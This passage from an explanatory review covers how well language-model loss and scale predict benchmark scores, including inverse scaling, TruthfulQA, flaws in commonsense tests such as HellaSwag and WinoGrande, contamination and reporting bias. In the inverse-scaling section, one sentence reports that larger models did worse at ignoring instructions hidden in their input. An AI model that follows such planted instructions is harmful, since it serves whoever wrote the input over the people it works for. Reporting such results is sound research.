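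Some of the other 61% may still be predictable. A test with an S-shaped curve counted as irregular, even though a logistic formula might fit it well once enough of the curve was visible. A test can also show no trend because the models are too similar or too weak. But a researcher who extends a straight line from small models needs to know in advance that the test is regular, and often cannot tell.

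Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the trend can depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. They compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed to do better when they measured it on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

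Small differences between studies matter too. Two studies tested models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. As the loss fell, scores moved up and down in one study but followed a clear upward trend in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer options. On BoolQ, the trend was visible only in the study whose models covered a wider range of losses.

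### When the training text stays the same

Loss is a much better guide when researchers compare models trained on the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. For each one, they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the right answers to nine tests, six of them tests of common sense. The two were related by a shifted power law:

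L_test = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The E terms are the lowest losses the models could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. Changing the number of parameters or the training settings barely moved the curve, and neither did replacing the usual transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, and removing duplicates from the same text also moved it, but less.

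Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in test scores. Their models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve of score against loss, so a small model trained for longer scored about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

These findings are compatible with the 39%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers, which is smoother than a score. On ARC Challenge, for example, the Mamba models never scored above chance, although their loss followed the curve closely. We can also know that two models with equal losses will get similar scores without knowing what score a model will get at a loss that no model has yet reached. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, accept both results. They recommend using loss to choose between designs trained on the same text, because the design that needs less compute to reach a given loss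 should also need less to reach the matching abilities. The developer can make this choice without knowing what those abilities will be.

Some laboratories have forecast scores successfully. OpenAI reported that the methods it developed for GPT-4 behaved very predictably across scales. Meta forecast the ARC Challenge score of Llama 3.1 405B by predicting the model's loss on the right answers and then converting that loss to accuracy. It reported that the forecast was only slightly too low. Meta fitted the curve from loss to accuracy partly to its older Llama 2 models, which were much larger than the small models it used to predict the loss, so it already knew what the upper part of the curve looked like. A laboratory whose new model is far ahead of every earlier one would have to guess that part.

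### Predicting from more than the average loss

The average loss can hide gains on the few tokens that need common sense. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) therefore proposes weighting each token by how much it matters for a particular ability, then predicting the test score from the weighted loss.

Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast a language model's test scores. Its inputs are the probabilities the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens and the model's test scores so far. The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 training runs with public data. They then gave it test scores from the first 20% of new runs and used it to predict the remaining scores.

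Across 66 tests, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss. In predicting which of two models would finish with the higher score, NeuNeu was right 77% of the time and the logistic curves about 64%. NeuNeu's accuracy varied by test, with an average error of 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ.

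A version of NeuNeu given only the earlier scores, and no losses, still beat the logistic curves on nine of the ten main tests. A model's earlier scores on a test thus seem to be more informative than its average loss, which makes sense if each test has its own curve. But because NeuNeu relies on earlier scores, it can only predict how a model already in training will finish. The largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters, and a developer could not use NeuNeu to predict what a model a hundred times larger will be able to do before starting to train it.

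### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find examples, which received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. People found the winning tasks easy and agreed with at least 98% of the official answers.

One winning task added the word "not" to ordinary questions, such as "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with *dog* and *pigeon* as the options. Small models scored about as well as random guessing, and many larger ones, trained with more than about 10²² operations, scored worse, probably because they had learned enough to connect beagles with dogs but ignored the negation. In another task, a model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake, which is usually the right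 prediction in ordinary text.

McKenzie and colleagues identified four reasons a model's test score can get worse while its loss keeps improving. The model may follow what it remembers instead of the prompt, imitate bad patterns in its training text, solve an easier task than the one it was given, or draw the wrong lesson from examples in the prompt. In each case, something that helps the model predict text, or do most tasks, hurts its score on the task being tested.

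Many of these trends later reversed. According to *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), scores on six of the eleven tasks began to rise again in the largest PaLM models. With one solved example in the prompt, none of the eleven showed a lasting decline. GPT-4 did well on several of the tasks but still corrected a spelling mistake that it should have copied. The trends may have reversed because models learn the easy, misleading task first and the intended one later.

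A trend among small models can also reverse in larger ones. In a task where a model had to ignore instructions hidden in its input, performance improved with size at first and then declined. The contest can't show how common these failures are, because the entrants were looking for them.

### The case of TruthfulQA

The best-known example of inverse scaling is TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions written to elicit popular misconceptions from language models. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version, with 175 billion, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

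The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. In most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues argued that this was a natural result of better prediction, because people often write false claims, such as that broken mirrors bring bad luck. They expected that making GPT-3 five times larger would not improve its truthfulness much.

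Two features of the test exaggerated the trend. Lin and colleagues had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which made the test unusually hard for that model. They also counted "no comment" and irrelevant remarks as truthful, so a small model could score well by saying little. Neither feature explains the whole trend, because GPT-Neo/J showed the same decline even though the researchers had not selected questions against it, and larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which required an answer. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into plain trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

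DeepMind's later results suggested the opposite. On a multiple-choice version, without solved examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 29.5% and Chinchilla, which has the lower loss, scored 43.6%. These scores can't be compared with the 58%, which was for written answers. If better prediction of text made models repeat more misconceptions, Chinchilla should have scored lower than Gopher.

A possible explanation is that the web contains corrections as well as superstitions. To predict text well, a model has to learn which writers believe in seven years of bad luck and which debunk it, and a good enough model may learn to answer factual questions as the debunkers would. The two models' training text also differed, so the lower loss may not be the only cause.

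TruthfulQA also appears on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. With solved examples in the prompt, small versions of Gopher did no better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored more than 20 points above chance. Depending on the models and prompts, TruthfulQA could serve as evidence that truthfulness falls with size, appears suddenly, or improves as loss falls. A forecaster who extended the GPT-3 trend in 2021 would have got the direction wrong for Chinchilla.

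### What loss can and can't forecast

Averages over many tests are easier to forecast than single scores because some of the errors cancel out. If forecasts for 46 tests had independent errors of typically 4 points each, the forecast for the average would be off by only about 0.6 points. Averaging also smooths out jumps in single scores when they happen at different model sizes, much as the separate pieces in the quantization model add up to a smooth loss. Errors that affect every test, such as a wrong prediction of the loss or a change in the training text, do not cancel. We can therefore reasonably expect a model with a much lower loss, trained on similar text, to do better on average across a broad set of tests.

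Forecasting whether a model of a particular size will have a particular ability is much harder than forecasting its loss. Such a forecast is most credible when small models already beat guessing on the test, the training text and question format will stay the same, and existing models have shown the upper part of the curve. Common-sense tests such as HellaSwag and Winogrande meet the first condition, since scores on them improved from the start in Du and colleagues' study. The beagle question shows how much can depend on keeping the question format the same. The same models could get better at an everyday question and worse at its negation, so a forecast for one form would have been wrong for the other.

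## How commonsense test scores rose as models grew

In 2021, Li and colleagues used six language models of different sizes to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people on four tests of common sense. For three of the tests, their estimates were more than 100 trillion parameters, over 350 times the size of their largest model. Scores have since risen much faster than this forecast implied. How much common sense the higher scores show depends on the questions and on how a model without common sense could answer them.

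### The Winograd schema

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. A reader can't tell who "they" are from grammar alone and has to know why a council might refuse a permit.

Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 to test computers with pairs of sentences like this, and called the test the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. The two sentences differ by a word or two, and this reverses the answer. People must find both easy, and simple facts about words must not give the answer away. The rules exclude a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills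 can't be pregnant. They also exclude one about a racecar that overtakes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

The challenge uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picked the thing mentioned first would be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it would score about 50%, the same as guessing. A program that relied on any other clue unaffected by the changed word would also score about 50%.

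In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a program scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions, and in November another scored 90.1%. Researchers including two of the challenge's creators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, then concluded that success on Winograd schemas "is not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

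The set was also small and imperfect. Davis could write only about three pairs an hour, and some of the questions broke the rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" removed or repaired. People remove trees and repair roofs, so the association between the words is enough to answer the question. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier research had found such associations in 13.5% of the questions.

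### Four larger tests

WinoGrande is one of four much larger tests that overlapping groups of researchers published in 2019. The table gives a shortened question from each. The last column shows the best score a model reached in the original study, after training on thousands of similar questions.

| Test | Sample question | Right answer | Chance | People | Best model in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
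| HellaSwag | A dog is running around to avoid a bath. What does the woman with the bucket do? | Gets the dog wet, and it runs away again | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% |
| WinoGrande | Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so he had less time to get ready. Who did? | Robert | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% |
| Social IQa | Alex spilled food all over the floor. What will Alex want to do next? | Mop up | 33.3% | 84.4% | 64.5% |
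| PIQA | How do you make an outdoor pillow? | Blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% |

All four groups tried to stop models from answering correctly without common sense. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) replaced an earlier test called SWAG, on which the language model BERT had scored 86.7%. BERT still scored 74.8% when the researchers hid the scene and showed it only the possible endings, because it had learned to recognise the style of the simple language model that wrote the wrong ones. For HellaSwag, a better model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept replacing those that BERT could easily detect.

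For WinoGrande, paid workers wrote pairs of sentences, and Sakaguchi and colleagues discarded questions that a simple statistical classifier could answer. One discarded question described a monkey that played with balls and ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program could answer it by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey liked. The filtering sometimes removed only one sentence of a pair, so about a third of the remaining questions are unpaired, which weakens the original design's protection against such shortcuts.

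*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) took some of its wrong answers from people who had answered a different question about the same scene. For example, having slippery hands is a good answer to what happened to Alex before the spill, but not to what Alex will want to do next. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) asked people to write a household goal, a solution that works and a similar one that doesn't. In about 60% of its questions, the solutions differ by only one or two words. In the pillow question, the wrong solution is to blow into a tin can.

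The human scores for HellaSwag and PIQA are majority votes, which makes them higher than a typical person's score. If five people were each right 82% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 96% of the time, which is roughly the human score on HellaSwag. Real people tend to miss the same questions, so the average person probably scores between 82% and 96%. A model that matches the human score may therefore outperform most individuals.

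### Six models, with and without the question

Li and colleagues tested Gopher and five smaller models that DeepMind had trained on the same collection of text. DeepMind had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the tests. The models received no training on the questions. The researchers calculated the average log probability that a model gave to the words in each answer option, and counted the option with the highest average as the model's answer.

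They then repeated the test without the question. If the options are equally plausible on their own, a model should do no better than chance on this answer-only baseline. Each cell in the table shows the percentage right with the question, then the percentage right without it.

| Parameters | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Social IQa | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 28.0 / 25.8 | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.0 / 35.5 | 62.6 / 60.2 |
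| 117 million | 33.5 / 29.2 | 52.0 / 50.8 | 43.7 / 36.1 | 65.5 / 62.1 |
| 417 million | 44.1 / 35.6 | 52.2 / 49.9 | 45.6 / 36.0 | 70.9 / 65.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 56.7 / 43.2 | 58.1 / 49.7 | 46.9 / 35.8 | 74.4 / 68.4 |
| 7.1 billion | 69.5 / 50.4 | 64.6 / 52.4 | 48.1 / 36.9 | 77.4 / 70.0 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 79.1 / 57.0 | 71.1 / 50.8 | 50.2 / 36.3 | 80.5 / 73.2 |

When the models were shown the question, every score rose with each increase in size. But Gopher picked the right HellaSwag ending 57.0% of the time without being shown the scene, more than twice as often as chance. HellaSwag's filtering had worked against BERT but not against later models. On WinoGrande, the answer-only score stayed near 50% at every size, so the rise from 51.3% to 71.1% in the score with the question came from using the whole sentence.

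The PIQA results give the least support to the idea that scale brings common sense. Between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, the score rose by 3.1 points when the model was given the question and by 3.2 points when it was given only the answer choices. Li and colleagues concluded that larger models were also better at exploiting flaws in the test, and that researchers should look at the difference between the two scores.

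That difference can also understate common sense. Blowing into a tin can and tying it with a rubber band is strange whatever the goal, so a model that rejects this answer without seeing the question may be using its knowledge of cans, the kind of knowledge PIQA is supposed to measure. The answer-only score reflects both such knowledge and cues like clumsy wording, and the experiment can't separate them.

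Test scores also depend on the scoring rule and the format of the prompt. Changing these moved the 7-billion-parameter model's HellaSwag score between 50.8% and 70.5%, a range of 19.7 points. That is twice what the model would have gained by growing to Gopher's size. The range was 16.2 points on PIQA, 4.6 on Social IQa and 2.3 on WinoGrande.

The scoring rule had the largest effect. Adding up the log probabilities of an option's words favours short options, because every extra word lowers the total. Averaging them favours long options, because the later words in a sentence are easier to predict. A third rule measures how much the question changes the probability of an option:

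score = ln p(option given question) − ln p(option alone)

Suppose the question raises the probability of the right ending from 0.001 to 0.01 and that of a wrong ending from 0.02 to 0.03. Scoring by total log probability picks the wrong ending, because 0.03 is greater than 0.01. The third rule picks the right one, because the question made it ten times as likely and the wrong one only 1.5 times as likely. This rule removes the advantage of endings that would sound plausible after any question, but it often gives lower scores.

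Li and colleagues also tried putting 64 solved examples in the prompt, which raised Gopher's score by 7.3 points on Social IQa and 3.5 on WinoGrande, but by 1 point or less on the other two tests. Adding relevant statements from databases of everyday knowledge hardly changed the smaller models' scores on Social IQa, and sometimes lowered them. This suggests that the models' main difficulty was not a lack of facts, unless the statements matched the questions poorly.

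### The forecast of 100 trillion parameters

To estimate the size needed to match people, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to each test's scores against the logarithm of the number of parameters, N. For WinoGrande, the scores in the table give

score = 5.9 + 5.7 × log₁₀ N

so each tenfold increase in size adds 5.7 points. Gopher's 71.1% is 22.9 points below the human score of 94%, which is about four more tenfold increases. The line reaches 94% at about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ parameters, or 2,300 trillion.

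For the other tests, the researchers estimated that a model would need 1.4 trillion parameters to reach the human score on HellaSwag, 102 trillion on PIQA and over 10¹⁸ on Social IQa. The Social IQa estimate is, if anything, too low. Scores on that test rose by only about 2.1 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and extending that line to the human score gives about 10²⁷ parameters. With 64 solved examples in the prompt, the same calculation gives about 5 × 10¹⁶. Because changing the prompt reduces the estimate by a factor of tens of billions, such a long extrapolation tells us little.

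The HellaSwag estimate looks more reasonable, but the scores were already levelling off. They rose by 18 points per tenfold increase in parameters between the 1.4-billion and 7.1-billion models, and by 6 points per tenfold increase from there to Gopher. At the slower rate, a model would need over 100 trillion parameters to match people on HellaSwag too.

Li and colleagues concluded that training ever-larger models might not lead to human performance soon. They suggested that models might acquire common sense more efficiently from images, from contact with the physical world or from direct training on commonsense questions.

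### What later models scored

The table shows later models' scores, most of which come from Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). UNICORN's developers trained the 11-billion-parameter model on six commonsense datasets, including these four. As far as their developers reported, the other models had no such training, though GPT-4's prompts included solved examples.

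| Model | Parameters | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Social IQa | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 79.1 | 71.1 | 50.2 | 80.5 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 83.4 | 81.1 | – | 82.3 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 7 billion | 76.1 | 70.1 | 48.9 | 79.8 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 65 billion | 84.2 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not published | 95.3 | 87.5 | – | – |
| UNICORN (2021) | 11 billion | 93.9 | 91.3 | 83.2 | 90.1 |
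| People | | 95.6 | 94.0 | 84.4 | 94.9 |

GPT-4 came within 0.3 points of the human score on HellaSwag in March 2023, less than two years after the forecast. On WinoGrande it scored 87.5%, 6.5 points below the human score, but by the forecast's straight line, a model would need about 170 trillion parameters to score that high. Training a model that large on as much text as Gopher was trained on would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about eight times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released a year after GPT-4. So GPT-4 was almost certainly much smaller than the forecast required.

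Much smaller models have also done well on HellaSwag. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It chose the right ending about 92% of the time when it could see all four endings together. Li and colleagues' line reaches that score at about 900 billion parameters. Seeing the endings together helped Qwen, which scored only 84% when the researchers calculated the probability of each ending separately and compared them. OLMo 2, an open model of the same size, scored about the same with both methods.

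Progress was slower on the other two tests, PIQA and Social IQa. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA was only about two points ahead of Gopher on each. Both models scored more than 30 points below people on Social IQa, although UNICORN, with far fewer parameters, came close to the human score. The format of Social IQa may be part of the reason. Of the four tests, its answers were the hardest for Gopher to predict. LLaMA's scores on it also varied a lot during training, which Touvron and colleagues took as a sign that the test may be unreliable.

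### Why the forecast failed

The six models differed in size but were trained on the same text, so the line shows the effect of increasing only the number of parameters. But Gopher was already too large for the amount of text it was trained on. With its original constants, the Chinchilla formula predicts that even an infinitely large model trained on that text would have a loss of 1.94 nats, the same loss it predicts for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

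If test scores depend on loss, the line for WinoGrande would have flattened long before it reached 94%. The forecast probably overestimated the gains from adding parameters alone, but developers did better than it predicted because they also changed the text and the training.

LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version was trained on a trillion tokens, over three times as many as Gopher. It scored higher than the model of almost the same size that Li and colleagues tested, by 6.6 points on HellaSwag, 5.5 on WinoGrande, 2.4 on PIQA and 0.8 on Social IQa. The 65-billion-parameter version used about the same training compute as Gopher and scored 77.0% on WinoGrande, a score the line reaches only at 2.5 trillion parameters. LLaMA's developers also changed the mixture of text and parts of the network, so the extra text may not account for the whole gain.

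A trend line fitted to the newer LLaMA models would not have predicted GPT-4's WinoGrande score either. Between LLaMA's smallest and largest versions, the score rose by 7.0 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would need about 17 trillion parameters to match the human score. Training on more text had raised scores at every size but had not made them rise much faster with size.

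Training on the questions themselves made an even larger difference. UNICORN, with 11 billion parameters, had already scored close to the human level. In *LoRA Land* (2024), Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model went from 49.8% on WinoGrande, no better than guessing, to 84.0% after training on examples. GPT-4 scored 83.2% in the same comparison without that training. Google's Gemma 7B rose only from 39% to 49% with the same training, still no better than guessing.

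Li and colleagues knew about UNICORN but left out such training to measure what a model learns from ordinary text. A model trained on thousands of WinoGrande questions may learn to apply knowledge it already had, or may learn habits of the people who wrote the questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that training on WinoGrande also raised scores on five related tests, including the original Winograd schemas, where the model scored 90.1%. The model had therefore learned more than the quirks of one dataset, but the tests were similar enough that what it learned could still fall well short of general common sense.

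### Faulty questions in HellaSwag

HellaSwag, the test on which models came closest to human performance, has serious flaws. Chizhov and colleagues used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared its judgements on a sample with those of human readers. The model agreed with the readers about as well as they agreed with each other.

Gemini found mistakes in grammar or spelling in 31% of the scenes, 24% of the right endings and 69% of the sets of wrong endings. In 85% of the questions, at least one wrong ending contained something utterly implausible. One such ending, which a reader can reject without reading the scene, recommended improving a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

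The researchers then removed the scenes and gave ten models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. For 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the right ending without the scene. The models also tended to prefer long endings. The smallest version of Llama 3.2 was right 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest and 59% otherwise.

Chizhov and colleagues concluded that HellaSwag can't adequately measure commonsense reasoning. But a good ending can be the best choice both with the scene and without it, so the 68% doesn't mean that the models ignored the scene in two-thirds of the questions. The questions that a model gets wrong when it sees only the endings are more informative. According to their figures, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 got about 40% of these right once it could read the scene. The 32-billion-parameter version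 got about 62% right under the same scoring method, and 83% when it could compare all four endings. A preference for well-written endings can't explain this improvement, because that preference had led the models to the wrong answer.

Faulty questions also limit what a high score can show about common sense. Gemini classified 8.0% of the questions as having more than one correct ending, and another 1.1% as having an official answer that was not the best one. A person with perfect common sense who guessed on the first group and missed all of the second would score about 95%, so GPT-4's 95.3% is about as high as a model could score through common sense alone. A model that scored 99% would probably have learned something about how the test was made, or have been trained on the answers.

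The same checks gave different results on other tests. When the researchers hid the goal in PIQA, the score of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell only from 86% to 77%. On WinoGrande, hiding the rest of the sentence reduced the model's score from 59% to 50%, which is chance. WinoGrande's options are single words, so a model can't use clumsy phrasing to rule one out.

### Seen questions and reworded ones

A model can also score well because it saw the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) searched training data for questions from WinoGrande's validation set. The Pile, a public collection of training text, contained none of them. RedPajama, a copy of the data behind the first LLaMA models, contained 22, or 1.7%, mostly because academic papers had quoted them as examples. The LLaMA models did not do significantly better on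 those 22.

The original Winograd schemas are much more widespread in training data. Earlier research found 58% of them in RedPajama and about 30% in the Pile. When Gevers and colleagues rewrote a sample of 100, the largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 88% to 66%. A score of 90% on the original schemas is therefore weak evidence of common sense in any model trained on recent web text.

The researchers took 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers aren't public, so models can't have seen them, and worked out the answers themselves. The largest Llama 2 model scored 79% on these questions and 78% on the public set. A sample of 100 has a typical error of about 4 points, but a model that relied mainly on remembered answers would have done far worse. Results were similar for physical common sense, where Gemma 3 12B scored 86% on PIQA and 85% on the English part of Global PIQA,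 a later test with fewer grammatical errors.

Rewording the questions affected scores more than contamination did. Gevers and colleagues rewrote every suitable question in WinoGrande's validation set so that the missing word came at the end, and all ten models in their main comparison did worse. The largest Llama 2 model dropped from 78% to 70%, and the smallest from 69% to 58%. Scores fell on questions about physical objects, people, numbers, time and space.

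Part of the difference may come from a change in scoring. In the usual version, researchers fill in each option and compare the probability of the words that follow. Those words are the same for every option, so a common word has no advantage. In the reworded version, they compare the probability of the options themselves, so a common word like "ball" may have an advantage over a rarer one like "sausage". Gevers and colleagues consider the second method a better measure of whether a model has understood the sentence. Neither method is easy to apply consistently. Google reported 83.7% on WinoGrande for its 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but Gevers and colleagues measured 66% for the same model, below the 74% they measured for the 9-billion-parameter version.

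The better models still improved with size when the questions were reworded. From the smallest to the largest Llama 2, the score rose by 9 points on the original questions and by 12 on the reworded ones. For the older and weaker Pythia models, the score on the original questions also rose by 9 points, from 54% at 1 billion parameters to 63% at 12 billion, but on the reworded ones it went from 53% to 52%.

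## What text leaves unsaid, and whose common sense is tested

Larger models score higher on most tests of common sense, but according to an old argument, training on text may teach them only part of it. People rarely write down what everyone knows. If common sense is mostly such knowledge, a model could be trained on everything ever written and still lack much of it. The tests have a related weakness, because the people who wrote them had to decide what everyone knows, and the best-known tests are in English.

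### Why people write more about murder than breathing

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, illustrated the argument with word counts. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. A program that treated such counts as real-world frequencies would estimate that people murder four times as often as they breathe, are late 15 times as often as they are on time, and win races six times as often as they lose them.

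Reporting bias is this mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. It arises partly because, as the philosopher Paul Grice held, speakers give listeners as much information as they need and no more. Someone who writes that John entered the room does not add that he blinked and breathed. People also prefer to write about what interests them. In 2006, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet plane crashes appeared more than twice as often in the web text. That is about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash, although the comparison is rough because the text also covers other years and countries.

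Some knowledge may hardly ever appear in writing, such as the fact that solid objects keep their shape or that you can't grab something out of reach. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that people are born with such knowledge or learn it by handling things before they can speak. At worst, they wrote, reporting bias might cap how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text.

Scaling laws don't solve the problem that people often leave obvious facts unsaid. If people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", a model lowers its loss by giving "green banana" the higher probability. Even a perfect predictor of text would therefore mislead us if we took its probabilities as a measure of how common each color is. It might still have learned that bananas are usually yellow, and show this when the context calls for it.

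Gordon and Van Durme also set out a reply to this argument. Writers reveal what they take for granted even when they don't state it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses often break, and nobody would remark that a tree had no branches if most trees had none. Gordon and Van Durme proposed that programs search for sentences like these. A language model trains on all of them, so it doesn't need to search. To predict the word after "I dropped the glass, but it didn't", it has to learn what usually happens to dropped glasses.

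### What smaller models learned

The first tests of this reply on language models gave mixed results. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) covered BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, none of which had more than about 1.5 billion parameters. Shwartz and Choi had the models complete phrases such as "The person is", then compared the probability of each verb with how often an average American does it in a lifetime.

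The models were more accurate than word counts for some common actions, including blinking and eating, but less accurate for breathing and thinking. They also overrepresented rare events even more than the text did. When BERT filled in the verb in "The person ___", its two most likely choices were "wins" and "died". Shwartz and Choi suggested that this came from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. On a measure of mismatch where zero is perfect, the word counts scored 2.9 and the models between 3.1 and 3.8.

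The models had similar trouble predicting what happens next. Asked to continue a story in which a man turns on a faucet, an early GPT model wrote that the water ran in a steady stream, while the largest GPT-2 wrote that the man's blood sprayed everywhere. The second answer shows a failure of common sense, but it isn't an absurd guess about text, because people seldom write stories about a faucet working normally.

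Shwartz and Choi also tried to use the sentences that reveal expectations, but the models they tested made little use of them. On a test of causes and effects with two options per question, the largest GPT-2 rated how plausible each option sounded and was right 61% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer position would have scored 55%. When the model also rated sentences in which the expected effect surprisingly failed to happen, its score fell to 60%, and most of the other models' scores fell too. The models often ignored negation. For example, they rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water.

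Language models did better at naming things from their properties. *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, 2020) found that models were very good at identifying an everyday concept when given properties that people associate with it. According to Shwartz and Choi, these models were weaker on properties that people perceive than on those an encyclopedia would list.

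Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, studied one perceived property, colour. They asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with text and models. Some objects, like carrots, have one typical colour, while others, like cars, can be almost any colour. In Google's collection of digitised books, writers named a colour in 5.6% of mentions of single-colour objects and 20.3% for any-colour objects. This fits the theory, because writers have no reason to mention that a carrot is orange.

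The best text-only model named the right colour for 42.9% of the single-colour objects. Choosing the colour that appeared most often before each object's name in the books was right for 43.9%. The models' estimates also matched the word counts (an average correlation of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched people's judgements (0.40). Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone, because nobody could remove it from as much text as models need.

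### The same test on larger models

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the colour test on much larger text-only models (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022). The table gives the percentage of single-colour objects whose colour each model chose correctly after seeing five solved examples. The GPT-3 sizes are estimates from outside OpenAI.

| Model | Parameters | Right colour |
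|---|---|---|
| Word counts in books | – | 43.9 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 53.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8 |

Across all the objects, the correlation between PaLM's answers and people's judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew, while the correlation with word counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. The larger models had therefore not simply become better at tracking word counts. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest PaLM model's errors and found only one clear mistake, that picnic baskets are red. The other nine involved ambiguous questions or quirks of the dataset.

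Without the solved examples, the same model was right about only 53.0% of the single-colour objects. It can't have learned the colours of hundreds of other things from the examples, so they probably helped by making clear that the task was to name typical colours.

Liu and colleagues could not tell how the large models had learned the colours. The models may have memorised longer passages that give an object's usual colour, or learned that a sentence about "most" bananas describes typical ones. Either way, the text contained enough information, and the limit that Paik and colleagues had called inherent applied mainly to small models. But colour is an easy case, because there are only eleven possible answers and people write a lot about food, animals and paint.

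### Whether a model needs to see or act

A stronger version of the argument is that no amount of text is enough, because common sense comes from perceiving the world and acting in it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is a prominent defender of this view. Yonatan Bisk, who led the work on PIQA, and his colleagues have argued that understanding a concept requires experiencing it. The octopus in the titles of the colour studies comes from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They argued that an octopus that had encountered a great deal of human language but had never been on land would struggle to understand what happens there.

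Training on images helps models learn the colours of objects. Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They compared it with text-only models by training a small network to predict an object's colours from each model's internal representations. The correlation with people's judgements was 0.64 for CLIP and 0.55 for the best text-only model. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) also reports an advantage for models trained with images, but even these models matched the colours mentioned on Wikipedia better than the colours people reported.

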